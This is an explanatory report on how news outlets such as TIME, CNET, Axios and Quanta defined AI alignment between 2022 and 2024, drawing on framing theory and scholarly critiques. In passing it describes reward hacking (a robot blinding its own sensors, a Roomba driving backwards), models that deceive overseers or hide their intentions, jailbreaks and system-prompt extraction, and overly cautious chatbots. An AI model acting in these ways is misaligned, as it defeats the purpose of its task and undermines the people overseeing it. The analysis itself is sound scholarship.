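# How news media defined AI alignment in 2022–2024, and what effect the definitions had

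## What alignment, jailbreak and extraction mean, and what a news frame is

AI alignment is the effort to make an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals or values that people intend it to pursue. People still disagree about whose goals those should be and how anyone could check that a system has them. Until late 2022, the term was used mainly by a fairly small research community. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reporters on general newspapers had to explain alignment to readers who had never heard of it, along with "jailbreak" and "extraction", two terms for ways of getting a chatbot to reveal what its makers want it to withhold. From 2022 to 2024, some reporters described alignment as an engineering task, while others described it as a moral dispute or a defence against human extinction.

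The effect of these definitions is harder to establish. Readers who first saw alignment described as a technical adjustment to a product may have thought the risk was milder, and legislators may have borrowed the same wording. But reporters may equally have taken their wording from the companies, or the definitions may have made no difference. Telling these possibilities apart requires some terms from AI research and the study of news.

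### What researchers meant by alignment

The concern behind AI alignment predates the term. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who set a machine to work and cannot easily interrupt it need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imagined office cleaning robot. The robot is trained by reward, a numerical score that the training process pushes it to increase, and its designer grants the reward whenever the robot sees no mess. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its own vision, covering a spill with something opaque, or hiding from the staff so that nobody can tell it about new spills. Without any malfunction, the last three would satisfy the instruction as written but defeat its purpose.

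Researchers call this reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues classed it among "accidents", which they thought it more productive to discuss as practical problems of machine learning than through scenarios of superintelligent machines. Journalists could therefore have drawn on an engineering account of the problem published six years before ChatGPT.

The word "alignment" came into use around 2014. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had been using the term "Friendly AI" and wanted one that sounded more neutral. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, and later the researcher Paul Christiano, adopted the new word but gave it other meanings. Christiano's became the best known of the narrow definitions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do. The system doesn't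 have to succeed, so an assistant that buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to please the employer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes this definition from the broader idea of a machine that shares human values, and notes that people sometimes overlook the difference.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, split alignment into a technical problem, how to encode principles in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative problem, which principles to encode. Gabriel then considered six things a machine might align with. A machine that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Following intentions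 avoids that problem, but intentions can be ill-informed or cruel. The preferences people reveal by their behaviour include addictions and spite, and people who have had little in life learn to want little. Even when those preferences are corrected for ignorance and poor reasoning, a well-informed person may still want to do harm. Objective interests are a better guide, though theft may be in somebody's interest. Gabriel settled on values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it, but conceded that it remains hard to decide which values to use and who selects them.

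OpenAI ran into the second problem in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that the company later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and retrained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. It used these predictions as the reward for training the first model further. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

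The team called this aligning the model with user intent. They acknowledged that it aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of judgements. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers, who had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, supplied most of the prompts.

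Defining alignment as following intent therefore requires specifying whose intent. The retrained model usually did what its user asked, even where harm might follow. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. That response follows the user's intent but not the intent of a developer who wants an inoffensive product. Following the developer's intent doesn't guarantee a good outcome for anyone else, either. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a business customer that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform. A chatbot that did so could be perfectly aligned with the company and bad for everyone who used it. A short newspaper definition can easily lose this distinction between following a developer's intent and following human values, because "doing what we want" covers both.

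Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that one could solve the technical part of alignment first and leave the values for later. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which a system learns by maximising a reward, has the same structure as moral theories that tell people to maximise some good. It fits less easily with rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the total benefit. The methods may thus influence which values a builder can encode. Gabriel offers this only as a possibility, and wrote before chatbots trained on human prose had become the main object of concern. If the point holds, an account of alignment as pure technique omits both the ethics and the effect of the technique on which values can be encoded.

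Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alignment. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that alignment research had tended to concentrate on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, which leaves out the social question. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, acknowledged that no universally accepted definition existed. *Position* (2024) found that researchers were trying to align AI with intentions, preferences, instructions and values, and chose values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still records many definitions, some of them incompatible, and adopts a working one close to "behaving as intended". Because reporters in 2023 had no agreed definition to look up, it makes more sense to ask which of the available meanings they picked, and which they left out, than to mark their definitions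 right or wrong.

### Jailbreaks and extraction

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer's rules forbid. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to install software the manufacturer had not approved. Journalists and officials often call the restrictions "guardrails", a word that sometimes also means regulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes jailbreaking as a way to subvert a system's safeguards so that it behaves harmfully, and cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against 19 commercial systems. The term is defined from the developer's point of view. A chatbot that has been talked into breaking its rules is following its user's intent, and this is a failure only when judged by the developer's wishes or some wider standard of harm.

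"Extraction" is harder to define because security researchers use it for three kinds of theft. In the first, an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages of its training data, the text it learned from, which can contain names, addresses or copyrighted prose. Ouyang and colleagues listed the leaking of private data among the documented harms of language models. In the second, the attacker obtains the "system prompt", the hidden instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation to set the chatbot's tone and limits. In the third, the attacker copies the model's abilities by sending it many questions and training a second model to imitate its answers, which can be far cheaper than building the original. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included "model extraction" in its 2025 terminology of attacks on machine learning, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases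 Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*.

Jailbreaks and extraction overlap. A user who persuades a chatbot to recite instructions that its developer told it to keep secret has done both. A competitor who copies a model by asking it thousands of harmless questions has also carried out extraction, but may not have broken any of the model's content rules.

Social critics of the AI industry, such as the scholar Kate Crawford, use "extraction" in a different sense, to mean taking data, labour and natural resources to build AI. They are referring to writing and pictures that companies collect without payment, poorly paid data labelling, and the minerals and energy that computing consumes. A headline about "data extraction" could therefore be about something taken from an AI company, as is usual in security reports, or something the company took from others.

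### What a frame is, and what it cannot show

News scholars call the selection that goes into a definition framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article that researchers still use as a starting point, defined it as picking out certain features of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence can perform several. For example, the invented sentence "Engineers are fine-tuning the chatbot to stop it giving offensive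 answers" presents offensive output as the problem, the machine as the source of the cause, and fine-tuning by engineers as the remedy. It mentions no other remedy, so readers would have to think of any alternative themselves.

Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Wording alone caused that difference, but the finding applies only partly to alignment. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) repeats a distinction between equivalence framing, which restates the same information, and emphasis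 framing, which stresses some aspects of an issue over others. Definitions of alignment are a case of emphasis framing. "Doing what its developers want" and "following human values" are different propositions, so people who respond to them differently may be responding to the content rather than the wording.

Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, Entman also noted that a frame can have great power once a single term, such as "affirmative action", conveys it. After the term catches on, anyone who uses another risks seeming less credible or confusing the audience. If "alignment" came to have one meaning in the press, speakers who wanted a different discussion would have been at some disadvantage. This is a reason to look closely at even short glossary entries.

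Finding a frame in the entries is not evidence that they influenced anyone. Salience depends on the reader as well as the text, and Entman stated that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee its influence on the audience. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) applied Entman's 1993 definition to AI coverage before ChatGPT and also declined to assume that coverage causes opinion. They distinguished an article's topic, such as business or ethics, from its frame, which is the perspective from which it presents that topic. Many studies blur the two, and Graves-Sandriman criticises papers that claim to identify frames but list topics. Graves-Sandriman also reports the objection that definitions based on salience are too loose to be useful, and responds with tests taken from earlier work. These require a frame to have identifiable features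 of language, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher who proposed it.

Writers on AI and the media often confuse framing with agenda-setting, which is the media's influence on which issues people and politicians think are important, rather than on what they think about those issues. If coverage of AI multiplied after ChatGPT and AI then rose up voters' lists of concerns, that would be consistent with agenda-setting even if every newspaper had defined alignment differently, but it would not be evidence about the effect of any definition. To show framing, a study would have to find that people who encountered one definition came to hold different views about causes or remedies from people who encountered another.

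### Four framings of alignment

The rest of this report uses four framings as its coding scheme. The control framing presents alignment as a technical adjustment that makes a system do what its developers want. The values framing presents it as a question of which human values, and whose, a system should follow. The catastrophe framing presents it as the work of preventing powerful AI from harming or overpowering humanity. The present-harms framing concerns AI risk in general. It presents that risk as bias, misinformation, job loss and other harms already occurring, and it often competes with talk of alignment. Entman's four functions help to tell these framings apart.

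| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Output that developers do not want | Flawed training or instructions | A defect to correct | Better training, testing and filters |
| Values | No agreement on what AI should follow | Plural societies; a few people choosing for the rest | Unfair to impose one group's values | Public deliberation, fair procedures |
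| Catastrophe | Powerful AI beyond human control | Capable systems with the wrong goals | Reckless to proceed without a solution | Safety research, limits on development |
| Present harms | Injury to people now | Decisions about data, design and use | Unjust to those who bear the harm | Regulation, audits, legal liability |

The scheme is this reference's own and does not come from a published codebook. Its entries describe typical cases, and few texts will fill every cell. Preset categories can miss meanings that nobody anticipated, which is why Graves-Sandriman prefers to let frames emerge from the articles. But preset categories let a researcher ask the same four questions of a newspaper glossary, a statute and a company's safety policy, which otherwise have little in common.

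Texts also mix framings. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, an essay from December 2022, opens with the idea that machines should do what people mean, which is close to the control framing. It then describes a superintelligent machine that wipes out humanity to make paper clips, mentions job loss, bias and misinformation as more immediate risks, and asks whose values machines should learn. The essay disputes the catastrophe view, arguing that goals may not be separable from intelligence in the way the paper-clip scenario requires, but a coder who only counted alarming words might classify it under catastrophe. Coders therefore have to record whether a framing appears, who voices it and whether the writer accepts it.

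### A timeline, 2022–2024

News coverage could only have influenced decisions made after it appeared. The European Commission, for instance, proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so explainers written after ChatGPT's release could have affected only the later amendments.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
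- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration. The nations attending also mandate a series of scientific reviews, which has since produced Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
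- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm.
- 13 March 2024: The European Parliament approves the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- Late August 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.

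## Arguments that the wording of alignment steers thought

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make the fullest argument that the vocabulary of AI research misleads outsiders. Their examples include "alignment", "hallucination", "reasoning", "introspection" and "agent". They think the double meanings of these words help companies raise money and avoid scrutiny, and that journalists help establish the words in public use.

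### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Polysemy is when one word has several related meanings. It is usually harmless because context makes the intended meaning clear. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences, or conveys two meanings at once while remaining able to deny one of them. Puns are a harmless example. Their political example is George W. Bush, who cited the Dred Scott case, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans, as a mistake by the Supreme Court. They interpret this as a hint that Bush would be willing to overturn the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade, though he had not explicitly mentioned abortion.

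The term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", describes a practice that its coiners find throughout AI. Researchers or companies give a familiar word a narrow technical definition, then use it in front of people who know only the familiar meaning. Those people draw generous conclusions about what the system can do. If somebody objects that the system doesn't really reason or introspect, the speaker can say they meant only the technical definition.

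LaCroix and colleagues argue that glosslighting can arise without anyone lying, wherever a speaker uses an ambiguous word with a mixed audience and institutions reward the more impressive reading. This differs a little from their earlier definition of strategic polysemy, which depends on what the speaker intends. The looser version is more plausible, since few researchers set out to deceive anybody, but it needs different evidence. Internal memos could support a charge of deliberate deception, while a charge about foreseeable effects requires some evidence that audiences draw the more generous conclusions. For this, LaCroix and colleagues mostly offer headlines.

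They treat "alignment" the same way. In public and policy debate, they write, the word suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values, but what engineers do under that name is usually much narrower. One example is reward modelling, the step in which OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers its contractors would prefer. A company that announces an aligned chatbot may therefore seem to give an ethical assurance when it has committed only to a training method or a benchmark score. They add that when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand, unintended behaviour was called a bug, whereas "misalignment" makes a similar failure sound like a philosophical mismatch between people and machines.

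This argument supports the suspicion about the control framing, that reporters defined alignment too narrowly and so led readers to think of AI risk as a technical matter, less directly than it may seem. LaCroix and colleagues worry about nearly the reverse, that the public hears a grand meaning in a word engineers use narrowly. On their account, a reporter who wrote that alignment means tuning a model's output to its developer's preferences would be bringing the public's understanding closer to the engineers'. Their appendix, a table of plainer wording for researchers who talk to journalists and officials, matches the control framing almost exactly. It defines alignment as how closely a model's output matches developer or user preferences, and offers "software bug or design defect" as a simpler description.

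Critics citing earlier work on data labelling object that the word "bias" makes discrimination look like a glitch and hides the history and power behind it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make the same objection to "alignment" in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They write that "misalignment" is a euphemism when an automated system damages somebody's job prospects, credit score or criminal record.

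The two complaints lead to opposite predictions about readers who learn the narrow definition. If the moral overtones of "alignment" reassure people, these readers should trust AI companies less, but if technical language makes harm seem small, they should worry less. Paul Christiano, whose own definition of alignment is among the narrow ones, had a different worry. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a post from December 2022, he warned that companies were using alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots, and that people who found these annoying might turn against alignment itself. The researcher Stephen Casper shared this worry but denied that work on existential safety was separate from work on present systems. In 2023 The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argued more bluntly that so-called alignment research was mostly solving the old problem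 of building a product that people will pay for. These writers all noticed the product sense of the word, but none of them measured how the public understood it.

### The loop between headlines and companies

LaCroix and colleagues describe the media as part of a feedback loop. Researchers or companies introduce a term, and journalists adopt it, with some justification, because its use throughout the research literature makes it look like the industry standard. Human-sounding terms also make better stories. Headlines then "stabilise" a particular picture of AI, which influences company messaging and research agendas. Venture capitalists speed this up by rewarding evocative language.

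They illustrate the loop with "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods, rather than with "alignment". Anyone can now say that language models hallucinate without explaining the claim, while someone who wants to deny it because a program has no perceptions to go wrong has to explain a good deal first. This is a reasonable account of how a word becomes entrenched, and it resembles Entman's point about terms that become hard to avoid once they catch on.

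The argument by LaCroix and colleagues is also philosophical and supported by examples. They did not count headlines, date the appearance of a phrase in the press and then in company documents, or ask readers what they understood. One of the two main headlines they discuss reports the opinion of Anthropic's chief executive that AI models hallucinate less than humans. That is evidence of a company's words reaching the press, but they give no comparable case of a newspaper's wording reaching a company. The influence of news definitions depends on this second half of the loop, for which they offer only a plausible argument.

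Other scholars also expect frames to move in both directions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, traces how frames circulate between AI professionals and the public through news, social media and personal experience, and how people rework them along the way. If this is right, finding the same frame in a newspaper and a company blog does little to show which used it first.

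Such claims are hard to settle, as the name of the whole field shows. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly, according to LaCroix and colleagues, to attract funding and to distinguish the work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Language Log (2026), discussing their paper, noted that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" in 1956, and quoted the statistician Cosma Shalizi's opinion that this name would have left many fewer myths to contend with. Shalizi may well be right, but there is no way to observe how the field would have developed under the other name. Claims about "alignment" are somewhat easier to test, because different newspapers defined the term differently at the same time.

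### A word without a meaning, or with too many

LaCroix and colleagues assume that "alignment" has at least two definite meanings, but Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) doubt in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that people share even one. They take "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for terms with no fixed referent. Different groups read their own demands into such a term, which can unite them behind a cause that nobody has specified. Laclau thought this served power, because one group's particular meaning could pass for everyone's. Kirk and colleagues see a parallel in alignment, because hardly anybody objects to aligning AI with human values, but researchers don't agree on what that means in practice.

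The vagueness has to end when a developer trains a model, because the developer must decide which behaviour to collect judgements about and what to tell the people who judge it. Kirk and colleagues sort existing datasets by these two decisions. Researchers at OpenAI asked broadly for "good" summaries but told their raters in detail what made a summary good. Anthropic's researchers named specific qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness, but mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words. A Google team named safety and defined it by Google's own AI principles. A public website asks visitors which of two chatbot answers is better, without naming or defining a quality.

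Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state which arrangement they used, but don't say which is best. They also warn that leaving definitions open is not automatically more democratic, since the people who fill them in may be a few American crowdworkers. In its most general sense, "aligned with human values" can therefore describe a model that reflects Google's principles or one that reflects the tastes of visitors to a website.

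In a footnote, LaCroix and colleagues distinguish strategic polysemy, in which a term has several available meanings, from an empty signifier, whose meaning is indeterminate. If they are right, a reporter writing a good glossary entry would specify which sense a company is using. If Kirk and colleagues are right, an entry such as "making AI follow human values" is as empty as the term it defines, and a better one would identify who chose the behaviour and who judged it. Neither theory was tested on newspaper readers. Kirk and colleagues were writing for people who build datasets, and they use Laclau's theory as an analogy.

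Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński think the meanings are clear enough and the problem is that they conflict. Their June 2026 paper, *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separates three ideals, which differ both in what people are trying to align and in what they want to align it with.

| Ideal | What people try to align | What they align it with | Nearest framing |
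|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour of a system | Developers' intentions | Control |
| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | An outside moral standard | Values, present harms |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a very capable future system | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | Catastrophe |

Progress on one ideal can set back another. Reducing a model's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable and reduces the misinformation it spreads. But researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that a model with a firmer grasp of the truth can also better deceive its overseers, unless countermeasures are added. Training a model never to write anything objectionable in its visible reasoning improves what users see but may teach it to hide its intentions. A recommendation system built to maximise clicks poses the same conflict as the chatbot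 built to maximise time on a platform.

Jha and colleagues extend this argument to law. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the three ideals. An auditor could therefore test whether a model can copy itself when the official in charge is worried about demographic bias, or the other way round.

They also answer critics who think the ideals seldom clash in practice. They grant that some measures can serve more than one ideal. For example, filtering training data may help against both social harms and a takeover, with little loss of the abilities that matter for reliability. But they expect anyone who claims that the ideals are broadly compatible to argue for it. This puts the burden of proof rather heavily on one side, since they have identified plausible conflicts without establishing how common or serious they are, and they offer some of these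 as questions for future experiments. They argue that nobody can measure a trade-off before distinguishing the things traded, which seems fair. The paper does establish that the choice of definition can matter in principle, because a person who acts on one ideal will sometimes do what another forbids. It does not establish whether officials took their definition from a newspaper.

They trace "AI alignment" to research on AI takeover around 2016, and say that academics and companies picked it up afterwards. Their best-known example of the reliability sense is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which came out before ChatGPT. So specialists had begun to narrow the word before most reporters had to define it.

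### "Ethics" against "Alignment"

During 2023, "alignment" also became a label for a group of people. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI training, and other researchers objected that it focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Exchanges like this one created the impression of two camps. Bristow and colleagues describe that impression and try to refute it in a paper first released in December 2023, capitalising "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes.

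In the stereotype, Ethics people care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers. They trace these problems to society, regard recent excitement about AI as hype, and hold developers responsible for what they build. Alignment people care about human extinction, which they trace to the technical difficulty of specifying human goals. They think the excitement is justified, and they draw on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good possible, and on longtermism, which gives people in the far future equal moral weight. Ethics people accuse Alignment people of being a narrow elite that diverts money and attention from people suffering now. Alignment people accuse Ethics people of dismissing catastrophe without an argument, and of mocking language models as "spicy autocorrect" instead of asking what they may become.

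Bristow and colleagues accept that some of the differences between the two groups are real. The groups disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and they come from different academic disciplines. Ethics researchers tend to give priority to the worst off, while Alignment researchers tend to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations. But both groups want stronger regulation, think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and fear that flaws built in today will be hard to remove later. Many people belong to neither group, including open-source developers, security specialists and people who want faster progress.

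Bristow and colleagues say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict. They also argue that talk of extinction suits media companies, because it is dramatic, and AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful. These motives are plausible, but Bristow and colleagues counted no articles. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every charge. The division also exists outside the media. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped the networks of authors and papers in AI safety and AI ethics, measuring how often links stayed within one field and how many steps it took to cross to the other. Jha and colleagues report that the study found that researchers strongly tend to cite their own side.

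The stereotype makes it harder to claim that a control definition simply took over. A newspaper reader in 2023 could see "alignment" described as a way of training chatbots in one article and as the creed of people who fear extinction in another. A reader who distrusted the creed might well have dismissed the training method too.

### Replies

One reply is that technical senses of ordinary words are common and do little harm. When a physicist says that a man standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work, nobody concludes that holding it takes no effort. LaCroix and colleagues concede that sciences normally begin with everyday words and then make them more precise. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, whose 2001 article with David Clarke they cite, goes further in defending ambiguity. *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (2026), a post on her blog Making Science Public, summarises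 work by the philosopher Beckett Sterner, who found that multiple meanings can help or harm science depending on the context.

Newspaper readers may lack the context to tell which meaning of a word is intended. In *AI literacy and the case for polysemy awareness* (2026), Nerlich recalls a talk by Ian Wilmut, one of the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep. Wilmut said "copy" dozens of times as a neutral term, apparently unaware of how it sounded to people who had been hearing about replicants and photocopied humans. The anecdote suggests that speakers can be misunderstood without meaning to mislead, but it doesn't show that anyone's opinion of cloning changed. Nerlich argues in *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) that ambiguity can amuse and bond people who are roughly equal, but lends itself to manipulation when one side knows both meanings and the other doesn't. A company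 talking to the public usually has that advantage, which reporters could reduce by explaining the terms.

One experiment gives the harmless view some support. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave American readers explanatory articles with or without humanlike descriptions of AI, and found little or no immediate effect on opinions. Articles warning of AI's dangers did change some views. However, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) argued from two experiments that the choice of term matters. Neither paper tested "alignment". Still, Hou and colleagues' result weakens the idea that a word's overtones alone change opinions much, at least in one sitting. Definitions may still have an effect, since they differ in substance as well as wording.

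A narrow definition can also be more honest. Outsiders can check a claim such as "we trained the model on rankings by about 40 contractors", but they can't check "we aligned it with humanity". On this view, reporters who used the control framing in 2023 were describing what companies actually did, without crediting them with settling moral questions. This argument works well for an account of a company's methods but less well for a definition of alignment as a whole, since a reader who learns only about the training has no reason to suspect that anyone disputes whose preferences count. A reporter can fix this by adding one sentence about that dispute.

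The last reply is that vagueness lets people cooperate. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns use what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy without settling their different reasons for it. For example, one group could back outside testing of AI models because it fears discrimination, and another because it fears loss of control. Shira Gur-Arieh and coauthors, in work summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), likewise say that ambiguity is crucial in law and democratic life, though they are criticising language models that settle contested terms too decisively.

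This argument works well for vague treaties but less well for vague glossaries, because the parties to an incompletely theorized agreement know that they disagree. An official who has seen only one meaning of "alignment" doesn't know that others use the word differently, and may agree to an audit that tests for the wrong thing.

### Four tests of media influence

To show that a news definition changed public opinion, a law or a company's language, a researcher would need evidence of four kinds.

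1. The definition came first. Reporters must have published it before the opinion formed or the drafters wrote the clause. Dates of origin are easy to get wrong. A popular story credits "hallucination" in AI to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI, but LaCroix and colleagues trace it to a 1982 report on summarising text, and to work on images from 1985.

2. Its wording recurs. A later document should repeat something distinctive, such as an unusual phrase or a list in the same order. "Human values" is far too common to count. Even a close match may mean that both writers copied a third, and the lack of one proves little, because drafters paraphrase.

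3. Exposure changes views in an experiment. Researchers should assign people at random to read different definitions of alignment and then compare their opinions about risk, responsibility or regulation. A comparison between a definition and a frightening article would answer another question. The result would also apply most directly to people like the participants, which seldom means legislators with expert staff.

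4. Rival routes are ruled out. A company may have briefed the reporter and the legislator separately, or both may have read the same research paper. The release of ChatGPT may have changed minds whatever the newspapers wrote. Drafting records and lobbying files can help to separate these routes, as can comparisons between places where coverage differed.

An experiment can show that a definition is able to change people's minds, but not that it did so between 2022 and 2024. Dates and matching wording can link a particular article to a particular document, but until someone has looked for a shared source, it is equally possible that both texts drew on one.

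## How news glossaries and explainers defined alignment

TIME magazine's 2023 guide to AI described alignment as an unsolved problem on which humanity's safety might depend, while the technology news site CNET defined it as tweaking a product. Most other outlets' definitions fell between these two, and several combined both ideas in a single entry.

### TIME and CNET compared

TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, published when GPT-4 was new and the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, called the alignment problem "one of the most profound long-term safety challenges in AI". CNET's glossary was out by September 2023, and BusinessGhana reprinted an early version as *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know*. CNET defined alignment as "Tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome", and gave "moderating content" and "maintaining positive interactions toward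 humans" as examples.

Entman's four functions of a frame (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy) help to show how the two definitions differ. TIME describes a future problem. Today's AI cannot overpower its designers, but many researchers expect that one day it might, and it could then harm humanity while pursuing some arbitrary goal or as part of a strategy to gain power. Readers have to infer CNET's problem. If an AI needs tweaking, its output must fall short of what somebody wants, and the word "better" suggests that the product already more or less works.

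TIME traced the danger to current ways of training AI. It also cited "many critics" who say that business incentives lead the big laboratories to devote their attention and computing power to making AI more capable. CNET gave no cause, but its reference to tweaking suggests a small fault, so a reader who wondered about the cause would probably have thought of a machine that needed adjusting rather than of business incentives.

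TIME also left moral judgement to critics, who complained that work on the problem was "taking a back seat". The closest CNET's entry comes to a moral term is "positive", a word used as much in customer service as in ethics.

The remedy in TIME's entry is research on aligning AI with human values, which the entry describes as difficult and not fully understood. The entry recommends no policy, but it ends with a cross-reference to "Competitive pressure", which explains that companies have an incentive to neglect alignment research and that some defend building more powerful systems by saying theirs will be safer than their competitors'. A reader who followed the reference might well have concluded that the incentives had to change, perhaps by law. CNET's definition consists almost entirely of a remedy. It doesn't say who does the tweaking, although "moderating content" suggests the developer.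 Developers can tweak their own products without help, so the definition gives voters and regulators no role.

TIME's entry was about 120 words long and CNET's was 23, so some of the contrast is due to length. But CNET could have specified whose outcome it meant in an entry that short. Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know* (2023) also used 23 words, and it specified that alignment concerns whether "the goals of the people building AI" match the goals of their systems.

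A bigger complication is that each glossary covered the other's topics under different headings. TIME had entries on bias, the poorly paid workers who label data, and "hype". The last of these set out the argument that AI companies distract regulators from existing harm by stoking fears of an apocalypse. CNET defined "AI safety" as a field concerned with AI's long-term impacts and the possibility that it could suddenly become a superintelligence hostile to humans. It also had an entry for "foom", the idea that once someone builds a machine with general intelligence, it might already be too late to save humanity.

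CNET's readers therefore did read about catastrophe, a few lines away from alignment, but nothing connected the two. Khan's *ChatGPT Glossary*, a later version, added the story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paper clips. It again did not mention alignment, though the story is the standard illustration of what alignment researchers fear. If CNET's wording affected how readers thought about risk, it more likely kept them from linking alignment to catastrophe than from learning about catastrophe at all.

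### Definitions that mixed the framings

The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, defined the alignment problem as a "discrepancy between our intended objectives" for a system and what it produces. It added that a misaligned system can perform at an advanced level and still act against human values. Its example was Google Photos, whose image-recognition software tagged pictures of Black people as "gorillas" in 2015. This use of "alignment" covers a present harm of the kind that TIME put under "Bias".

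The example fits only half of the definition. Software that mistakes people for gorillas has failed at the task its developers set, so it does not show how software can perform well and still violate human values. A recommendation system that succeeds in holding people's attention by showing them falsehoods would have been a better example, because nobody could blame the problem on poor accuracy.

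Axios published its list on 23 November 2023. Its alignment entry is close to the control framing because it uses the builders' goals as the standard, but unlike CNET's, it describes machines as having goals of their own. Axios then defined "existential risk" as the danger that a powerful system might threaten humanity's future through malfunction, unintended consequences or "failures of alignment". This second entry showed readers why the match between the builders' goals and the machine's might matter a great deal. But under these definitions, a machine that caused great damage by carrying out its builder's terrible goals would not count as a failure of alignment.

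A December 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine began with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old Symbolics computer that a programmer could type after an error to make the machine guess the intended instruction. The essay also described a programmer who attached a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network to stop it bumping into furniture. The network rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, so the Roomba started driving backwards.

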